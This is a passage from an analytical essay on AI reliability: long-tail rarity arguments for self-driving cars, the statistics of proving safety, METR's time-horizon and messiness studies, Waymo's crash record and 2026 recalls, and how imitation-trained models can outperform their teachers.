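The NESS's *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021) uses a less encouraging analogy, a football field divided into ten stretches, the first ten yards long and each later one twice as long as the one before. The last stretch is 5,120 yards long, slightly more than the other nine combined.

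If experience grows exponentially, nines of reliability can arrive at regular intervals, as Karpathy describes, even with a long tail. If each nine needs 100 times as much experience as the last, and a fleet's total mileage grows tenfold every two years, each nine takes four years. If the fleet stops growing, the next nine takes far longer. So a company whose fleet stays small could seem to stall while a rival with a growing fleet keeps improving, even if their software is equally good.

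### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, complain that engineers talk about the long tail without defining it. They argue that the main problem, which they call the curse of rarity, is that dangerous events are very rare and also involve many variables, such as the weather, the road and the behaviour of everyone nearby. They do not think the exact shape of the distribution is essential.

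Liu and Feng's argument starts from how a neural network learns. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how each one would change the network's settings, and applies the average change. Suppose only one example in a million involves danger, and the ordinary examples don't, on average, change how the network handles it. Each ordinary example still pushes the settings in a random direction, and this noise drowns out the useful signal. Under some simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that the average change then has at least a million times the variance it would have if the program left out the ordinary examples.

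Standard methods for unbalanced data can work when common examples outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to one, according to Liu and Feng. In safety-critical parts of driving, the ratio often exceeds a million to one. Making a car safer worsens the problem, because it leaves fewer dangerous moments to learn from. A car that has a dangerous moment every 1,000 miles produces 1,000 examples in a million miles, while a car that is a hundred times safer produces ten.

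Liu and Feng describe three ways to deal with this problem. Developers can train only on the dangerous moments, although those moments are hard to pick out of the data. They can build systems that generalise better. They can also make dangerous situations rarer, for example by having the car drive defensively or placing extra sensors along the road.

People typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, without meeting most of the dangers they will later have to handle. This suggests that the difficulty with rare dangers comes from how current systems learn rather than from driving itself, and that better generalisation could reduce it. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly people learn, since learner drivers have already spent years finding out how objects and other people move.

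### Why proving safety is slow

Even if a car is already safe enough, showing this takes a long time. Suppose it fails at a rate of *F* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)<sup>n</sup>, or about *e*<sup>−nF</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *F*, testers need so many failure-free miles that a car with a rate of *F* would have had at most a 5% chance of managing them:

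$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to American roads in their 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

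That is the best case, because a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20%. Driving that far would take the same fleet 400 years.

At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a fatal crash. By the same formula, that record could only rule out a death rate more than 200 times the human one. Injury rates are much easier to test, which is one advantage of judging cars by injury crashes, as Waymo does, rather than by deaths alone. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by that formula fewer than four million injury-free miles would have been enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than the human one.

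Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release, partly because test fleets are too small. A fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months at the same pace, but a company is unlikely to run that many unless it is already carrying passengers. It can therefore collect the evidence only by exposing people to cars it has not yet proved safe. A standard ten times stricter requires ten times as many miles, and a major software update may make the earlier miles less relevant.

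Reliability is easier to demonstrate in a rule-bound task. AlphaGo Zero won 100 straight games against an earlier version, which was enough to show with 95% confidence that it would lose fewer than 3% of such games. But this calculation assumes that future trials resemble past ones. In a messy task they may not, and you couldn't learn how a car handles black ice from a million miles of driving in Arizona.

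Simulation can reduce the testing needed to show that a car is reliable. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* explains importance sampling, in which the simulator stages dangerous situations far more often than they really happen and then corrects for this. If a car cuts in dangerously on one real trip in a million but on one simulated trip in ten, each resulting crash counts as 1/100,000 of a crash. Liu and Feng caution that the method can become very inefficient in complicated scenes. Its results also depend on the simulator's accuracy, so the simulated roundabout with the wrong gaps between cars would still give the wrong answer.

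### Whether messiness slows progress

If these arguments are right, machines should do worse on messy tasks and also improve more slowly on them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has looked for both effects.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested language models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and recorded how long skilled people took on most of them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a task takes people when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. This horizon doubled about every seven months over this period.

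They also rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness factors", giving one point for each factor present. Most of the factors fit the problems that driving has:

| Problem | Examples of messiness factors |
|---|---|
| New situations | The task has an unusual constraint; the system has to seek out information |
| Practice is difficult | Mistakes can't be undone; the system can't easily start again |
| Poor feedback | The task provides no way to check an answer; the effects of an action are hard to identify |
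| Unwritten requirements | The instructions leave out part of what counts as success |
| A world that doesn't wait | The surroundings change by themselves; the system must coordinate with others in real time |

After allowing for a task's length, each extra point of messiness reduced the average success rate by roughly 8.1%. The models struggled particularly when they had no easy way to check their work. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden mathematical function when each test of a guess used substantial resources.

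Messiness didn't visibly slow the trend, however. On tasks that took people less than an hour, language models' success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks, which is good evidence that models don't stop improving as soon as a task becomes somewhat messy.

Equal gains in success rate are weaker evidence about reliability, because failure rates can still fall by different proportions. Suppose success rose from 50% to 90% on the tidier tasks and from 20% to 60% on the messier ones. Both groups gained 40 points, but failures fell fivefold on the tidier tasks and only by half on the messier ones.

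The tasks were also not very messy. Their average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and none exceeded 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A computer could grade every task, and none involved working with other people. The ratings may also exaggerate the effect of messiness on success, since the researchers chose factors they expected to make tasks harder for current models.

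One small experiment suggests that people and machines don't always find the same things messy. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files meaningless names, and stopped telling the solver which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", failed to find it because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed.

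Unwritten knowledge made a larger difference. The researchers took several real problems from one of their own software projects and timed the project's maintainers and skilled outside contractors on them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One task was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer did it in five minutes and a contractor needed 93, while three AI models failed in about 30 attempts. Overall, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now says that a model's time horizon is closer to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in that time. A model could therefore match a newcomer and still be far behind a colleague who knows the project.

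In Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, Newman argues that people test AI on tasks that are easy to score, such as passing the bar exam, rather than on practising law. Easily scored tasks are also the easiest to train it on. His examples of harder-to-score tasks include managing a class of eight-year-olds and sorting out a team that is performing badly. A reader replied that some of these need access more than intelligence, since an AI that could read the team's messages might diagnose its problems well. That may be true, but nobody can measure a trend on such tasks until someone lets an AI try them.

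### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing test results to compare progress on different kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Level in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Maths contests, science questions and programming | Horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
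| Driving with Tesla's Full Self-Driving software | Judged by the distance between human interventions | About 20 months |

Performance varied enormously across areas, more than the rate of improvement did, and METR found no area where progress had clearly fallen below an exponential trend. Computer use was roughly two years behind programming but improving about as fast. Messiness may explain little of its low starting point, since more than 75% of the failures in one sample involved clicking in the wrong place.

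A forum essay, *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, questions whether horizon length is a good way to compare AI performance across many different areas. METR's own results partly support this doubt. In tests of video understanding, for example, longer videos were barely harder than short ones, so a horizon meant little. But driving has a natural measure, the distance the car travels before a human has to step in.

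We can use these figures to estimate how long each further nine takes. In METR's formula, a model's chance *p* of completing a task depends on the task's length *t* and the model's horizon *h*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

METR estimates that β averages about 0.6. At that value, a model that completes tasks of some length half the time needs a horizon five times as long to complete them 80% of the time, which fits the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured. At high success rates, each tenfold cut in failures (one more "nine" of reliability) takes about 3.8 doublings of the horizon. That is 27 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 15 months if it doubles every four. On this estimate, each nine takes about as long as the last, as Karpathy's description implies, and progress does not stall.

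The calculation extends the curve well beyond the range anyone has tested thoroughly. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, the same number the zero-failure formula gives (3 / 0.01). Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because faulty tasks distort high scores just as wrong labels do. All the tasks in METR's set are also self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration.

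Each doubling of the distance between interventions halves Tesla's failure rate, so a tenfold cut takes 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years. That is two to four times as long as the estimate for software tasks. Driving is the messiest task in the comparison and the only one measured in ordinary use, so the result fits the theory that messiness slows progress, but it is a single case. The data came from surveys and tracking apps, and owners may have switched the system on only where they expected it to work well. METR also thinks that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to include it.

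## City driving: from apparent stall to fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's cars drive with nobody at the wheel, and the company publishes their crashes and mileage. This allows a more direct comparison with human drivers than Tesla's figures for distance between interventions do. The cars now crash much less often than average drivers in the cities where they operate, although they arrived years later than some of the industry's leaders had promised. They still make mistakes that few licensed drivers would make, and they lost access to American freeways in November 2026 because of those mistakes.

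### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Cars could drive themselves in good conditions decades before anyone could hail a driverless taxi. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 conference where Ernst Dickmanns announced that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on the autobahn outside Munich. Brooks considered the demonstration monumental but thought average performance revealed little about the rare situations that were delaying driverless cars.

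Brooks was writing in May 2019, after several promises had failed. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, had predicted in 2015 that its cars would be fully autonomous by 2017. In 2017 he said that in about two years people would be able to sleep in them, and in 2019 he promised that by the following year a million cars would need nobody's attention. As a test, Brooks proposed counting the Teslas that were carrying paying members of the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver on 31 December 2020. He correctly predicted that there would be none.

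Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project, had hoped driverless cars would be common enough by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he expected them to join the roads gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, must be at least as far away, since it would have to be able to drive. A reader then pointed out that, in his full remark, Urmson expected small deployments to begin within five years and spread over the following decades. Brooks replied that the early deployments would run in limited areas, where a car can stop if it can't handle a situation, and that Urmson's 30 to 50 years referred to cars able to drive anywhere.

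Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix the next year, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. The small deployments therefore came on time, but the large ones were late. Urmson had said in 2018 that his partners wanted tens of thousands of vehicles by 2020 or 2021. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put Waymo's entire fleet at 4,488. Those cars still drive only in limited areas, as Brooks expected.

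The stall that Slate Star Codex described in 2017 was an impression that nobody could have measured properly at the time. Test cars carried a person who took over when something went wrong, so their crash rates reflected the person and the software together. According to an article that Brooks quotes, Uber was aiming for one intervention every 13 miles in 2019 and was far from achieving it. Not every intervention prevents a crash, and other companies may have been ahead of Uber, but a car that needs help that often would probably perform below the human range without it. Some of the apparent stall may have come from judging unfinished software by trips that a human had kept safe.

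### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing death or serious injury per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. That is three crashes where average drivers would have had about 58. Because three is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from about 85% to 99% below the human one. The count could also rise, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. Crashes causing any injury give a firmer comparison, with 0.67 per million miles against 3.77, or about 183 crashes against 1,024.

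The cars also seem to have kept improving after they passed the average driver. An example on Waymo's page uses an older total, apparently from the first half of 2025, of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The newer total is about 80 such crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the most recent 200 million miles had about 46, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, while the human benchmark barely changed. Waymo sometimes revises its methods, which could explain part of the drop. But the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that the crash rate per mile is falling. Crashes in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because there were many more cars.

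Waymo's advantage varies with the kind of crash. Average drivers would have had 404 injury collisions with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo's cars had 15. For pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7. The difference is smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 instead of 169, and these make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind by an inattentive driver. Better software may therefore be unable to prevent some of the remaining crashes as long as people drive the other cars.

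### How to build a human benchmark

Raw crash counts would be very misleading here. Companies with driverless cars have had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report a crash at all. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, not counting those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Waymo therefore builds its human benchmark in four steps:

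1. It takes the crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, and official estimates of the miles that people drove there. It keeps only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A driverless car that hits someone after 100 miles has done equally badly, yet it would look twice as bad next to the figure of one in 200.
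3. For injury crashes, it allows for the 32% that people don't report to the police, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. It makes no such allowance for serious-injury or airbag crashes.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

The third step raises the human rate a good deal, but Waymo's crash rate would still be lower without this allowance. The benchmark would then be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

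In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo adds unreported crashes to the human total, whereas the IIHS researchers removed trivial ones from the driverless total. They took the reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, from 2021 to 2024, and discarded about a quarter as duplicates or as incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads with the automation switched on. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the remaining 736.

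For Waymo's driverless cars, 64 crashes were left over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The table sets the two sources side by side:

| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's figure, all years to June 2026 | IIHS's figure for police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
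|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer | not covered |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Much of the overall difference comes from what each source counts. IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo did. The 68% figure from IIHS also includes collisions that only damaged property, where the cars' advantage is smaller. IIHS notes that a light knock can break an expensive sensor, which pushes a minor collision over the reporting threshold. The periods also differ, since Waymo's cars drove about four fifths of their miles after the IIHS data end. The Austin result is weak evidence either way, because Waymo only began limited operation there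 in 2024.

The San Francisco result is harder to explain. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in all five areas, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The reduction in each city therefore depends mainly on its human benchmark, which depends on the weighting in the fourth step. With the Los Angeles benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco record would be a 73% reduction instead of 90%. The two sources don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes in different years, but the claim that Waymo is much safer than human drivers is less secure for San Francisco than for Phoenix, where both methods give a large reduction.

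Neither source is fully independent of Waymo. IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily, and both sources take their crash counts from reports that Waymo filed. The law requires these reports, and NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent, so large omissions seem unlikely.

### Attentive drivers and newer cars

Average drivers include people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. In Cunningham's terms, average drivers are the weak comparator. Many people who ask whether a machine drives better than a human have a more careful driver in mind.

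Waymo does use a more careful comparator when it tests how well its software avoids collisions. This is a model of an unimpaired driver who is already looking at the hazard. The company can't turn the model into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. A rough calculation is still possible. Suppose that impaired or inattentive people drive a share *m* of all miles and account for a share *s* of all crashes. The crash rate of everybody else, relative to the average, is then

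$$\frac{1-s}{1-m}$$

Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18% of the human average. If careful drivers account for 90% of miles, they match Waymo only if the other 10% of miles produce 84% of all injury crashes. That seems too high, particularly because careful drivers also get hit by other people. If careful drivers account for fewer miles, the share of crashes from the remaining miles has to be even higher. So Waymo's cars probably injure people less often than an attentive driver would.

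The result is less clear for minor crashes. For careful drivers to match Waymo, the bad miles would have to produce 71% of crashes using IIHS's overall figure, but only about 42% in San Francisco. Up to 2024, a careful driver in San Francisco may have been about as good as Waymo at avoiding the kind of crashes people report to the police.

A crash in January 2026 shows why a self-driving car's actions in a particular case should be compared with what an attentive driver would have done. A Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, said it happened at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. A careful driver who couldn't see past the SUV might still have slowed down because of the children. We can't tell from average crash rates whether the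 car should have done the same.

Comparing Waymo with newer cars is also a stricter test, because they have better safety equipment. In a study of 25 million driverless miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall. Against cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so newer equipment explains only a small part of Waymo's lead.

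Driverless cars sometimes travel empty, with nobody inside to injure, which could lower their injury rate. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. A comparison with professional taxi drivers would be the best test of skill, but there are no public data on their crashes and mileage. There is also no crash rate for the best human drivers, who may go a lifetime without causing a crash.

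### Too few miles to judge deaths

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, crashes would have killed about three people if humans had driven Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's benchmarks count every vehicle in a fatal crash, which would raise the expected number to about five if fatal crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, as crashes of all kinds do. Both numbers are approximate because the national rate also covers freeways and country roads.

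With three deaths expected, drivers no better than average would have none about 5% of the time, and one or none about 21%. So even a record with no deaths would only just meet the usual standard of evidence, as the zero-failure formula implies. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison of death rates, and it doesn't report deaths separately. Any deaths confirmed in its records are included in the three crashes with serious injuries or worse.

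A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, so the fleet drove about 170 million miles in the following year. At that pace, it would reach 435 million around mid-2027.

In the meantime, simulations provide some indirect evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, since a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights won't start many fatal crashes. The second is more informative about skill, though it depends on a simulator that Waymo chose and on how realistically the simulated drivers behave.

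### School buses

Most of the failures that got Waymo into trouble in November 2026 don't appear in these crash figures because they didn't cause crashes. One group involved school buses. American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm, and stay stopped until it stops signaling.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Their software already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and move off to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations, all between late September and mid-November. It replaced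 the software throughout the fleet by 17 November and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

The problem continued. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

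On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* lists the investigation as RQ26006. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

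It isn't clear that the cars are worse than people at handling stopped buses. In the Austin case, human drivers made the same mistake five times, and a human also gave the wrong answer. A fair test would compare how often cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus per encounter, but NHTSA's count of incidents doesn't give that rate.

### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

The freeway failures are harder to excuse. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes closed for roadworks. The software either failed to recognise the zone or gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo stopped using freeways, changed the software to correct both faults and slow the cars near possible roadworks,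 and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo then tightened the limits on where the cars could go, but three more drove into a coned-off area on 9 November. That month another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder.

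California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in other states. It filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. At the end of the month, its only remedy for the closed-lane problem was to keep the cars off freeways.

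The second recall concerned police hand signals. In May a Waymo car correctly stopped when an officer directing traffic told it to. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and the software didn't keep following the instruction. When the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November.

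Other failures were similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that slowed for a flooded lane but didn't stop. Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because of flooding. In December 2025 its cars had shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

These situations are messy in the sense used in the previous section. A set of cones means a lane is closed even if there is room to drive between them, and an officer's signal still applies when a lorry hides the officer. Alexander expected trouble with ice and animals, which are physical hazards, but many of the failures of 2026 had more to do with knowing what other people want a driver to do.

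A person might occasionally make any one of these mistakes, but seven drivers wouldn't normally drive between the same kind of cones on the same day. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a single fault can appear in many cars at once. An average crash rate doesn't show this, because it counts seven related errors the same way as seven separate ones. Shared software also lets Waymo correct the whole fleet in about two weeks, which no regulator can do with human drivers. But both the school-bus and the construction-zone problems came back after a correction, as KataGo's weakness did.

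None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November led to a crash or injury. It is unknown whether the cars were still more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. Waymo's published comparisons cover only ordinary streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles to compare, and nobody seems to have measured how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The DMV had good reason not to wait for that evidence, because one car driving at freeway speed among road workers could kill several of them.

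### Limited areas and remote help

SAE International, an engineering organization, sorts automated driving into levels. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, which means they do all the driving within certain areas or conditions and must be able to stop safely by themselves. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could, but IIHS says no such vehicle exists.

Waymo maps an area in detail before its cars carry passengers there, and regulators also limit where the cars can operate. Until 21 November 2025, its California permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose, and the city of Los Angeles but little beyond it (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). A year later, Aguilar Prieto counted 13 operating areas across the country, five of which had allowed freeway trips (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Potter counted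 15 metropolitan areas with driverless rides (*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

The limits make the task narrower, since the cities in Waymo's crash data get no appreciable snow. But they don't make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark comes from the same counties and also contains almost no snow. The 82% is a fair estimate for the streets it covers, but it can't be extended to driving in a snowy city such as Minneapolis in winter.

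Remote assistance makes it harder to say what has overtaken human drivers, because the crash record reflects the combined work of the software and its human helpers, who together are a little like Cowen's centaurs. When the software can't interpret something, the car sends a question to a helper, who answers it but doesn't steer. Waymo says that remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely, and that an outside audit found the arrangement in line with good industry practice. Without knowing how often the cars request help, and what they would have done otherwise, nobody outside the company can say how much the helpers contribute. The Austin case suggests that the helpers sometimes make things worse.

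### Tesla and the other operators

Tesla also claims that its technology is safer than human drivers, but its robotaxi record doesn't allow the same test. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* notes that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS data contain ten police-reportable crashes by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 50 by Cruise, another operator, but without mileage these counts can't be converted into crash rates and compared with those of human drivers.

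METR based its estimate on Tesla's older Full Self-Driving software, which needs a driver ready to take over. The software's crash rate would therefore reflect the driver and the software together, and the same problem made the stall of 2017 hard to measure. Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, is newer, and NHTSA opened an investigation into it one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. The evidence that driverless cars are clearly safer than people comes from one company, so it is still unknown whether this is true of driverless cars in general.

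### Which drivers the cars have passed

The IIHS figures show that Waymo's cars had passed the average driver by 2024 at the latest, and their later record suggests that their lead kept growing. If Alexander was right that self-driving cars were within the human range in 2017, passing the average driver took up to seven more years. That is long for Kling's "few years", but his prediction was closer than that of the reader who expected working driverless cars to stay five years away for another fifteen to twenty. If the unaided software was still below the human range in 2017, it crossed that range in less time than these dates suggest.

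On ordinary streets in the cities it serves, Waymo's fleet injures fewer people per mile than the average driver. It probably injures fewer than an attentive driver would too, though this is least certain in San Francisco. The cars still misread situations that most people find easy, but their quick reactions, view in all directions and freedom from drunk driving prevent far more injuries than errors such as misreading traffic cones have caused so far.

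The cars haven't matched the range of driving that an ordinary licence covers. A newly qualified driver can use a freeway, follow a diversion through roadworks, remember what a police officer just said and drive in a town that nobody has mapped for them. In late November 2026, Waymo's cars weren't allowed on California freeways without a human driver, and the company didn't trust them to use freeways without one anywhere else.

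## Two possible ceilings: human teachers and the task itself

Two of the premises behind Kling's bet can fail no matter how fast computers improve. A system that learns by copying people may not be able to outperform them, and a task may leave little room above the best human performance. Either ceiling would hold a system near the human level, whereas a long tail of rare situations can slow it at any level of skill.

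### Five ways to beat the people you copy

Language models start out as imitators, because most of their early training consists of predicting text that people wrote. Cunningham, who defined the four grades of superhuman performance, also lists five ways in which an imitator could surpass people:

- Noise: people's answers contain random errors, which cancel out when a system learns the typical answer.
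- Specialisation: people mostly write about what they know. A system that predicts the likely answer to each question therefore answers like an entomologist about insects and like a hydrologist about water.
- Interpolation: a system can combine facts that different people know, and so answer a question that none of them could.
- Priors: a prior is an assumption about what kind of pattern to expect. A system with better priors than people may find a pattern in their records that they missed.
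- Tacit knowledge: people can recognise a persuasive advert without being able to write one. A system that has learned to predict their reactions can search for the text they would find most persuasive.

The effect of noise is easy to calculate. Suppose nine people guess the weight of a parcel. They are right on average, but each guess has a random error with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 3 kg. If the errors are independent, the average of the nine guesses has an error of only 3/√9 = 1 kg. More generally, if *n* people share a bias *b* and each has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the mean squared error of their average is

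$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging reduces only the second term. If all nine people also tend to guess 2 kg too high, the typical error is √(4 + 9), or about 3.6 kg, for one person and √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 kg, for the average. The average of a million such guesses would still be 2 kg too high. An imitator that learned the typical answer would have a smaller typical error than each of these people, but it would still make the error they share.

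How much an imitator gains from human specialisation depends on who writes about each subject. If everyone wrote about every subject, it would learn a blend of expertise and ignorance. Cunningham points out that an imitator will answer astrology questions like an astrologer, since astrologers write most of the text on the subject.

Interpolation needs no special insight. Suppose one person knows that a packed bag weighs 12 kg and that taking out the book saves 2 kg. Another knows that taking out the bottle saves 3 kg. Neither can say what the bag weighs without both items, but a system that has read what both wrote can work out that it weighs 7 kg. Cunningham's real example is GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which answered questions fairly well in Catalan even though only 0.02% of its training text was in that language. He infers that it could answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan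 speaker could.

For tacit knowledge, he cites a model that learned to summarise text from people's ratings of summaries. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. But the human writers may not have been aiming to meet the raters' criteria, so the comparison may overstate the model's ability. Learning from ratings also goes beyond pure imitation, though people still decide what counts as a good summary.

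### Learning chess from weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could outplay the chess players it imitated. They trained small language models to predict the next move in written records of games from Lichess, a free chess server, leaving out players above a certain rating. They did not show the models the board or the rules, or reward them for winning.

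One model learned from players rated up to 1,000 and another from players rated up to 1,300, and both reached a rating of about 1,500. By the Elo formula, the first model's 500-point lead over its best teachers would give it an expected score of about 95% against them. A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass its teachers.

The result also depended on how the models chose their moves. The models give every possible move a probability. If a model picks moves in those proportions, it blunders about as often as the people it copies, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, it can't beat its best teacher. To do that, it has to pick the most probable move nearly every time, a setting called low temperature.

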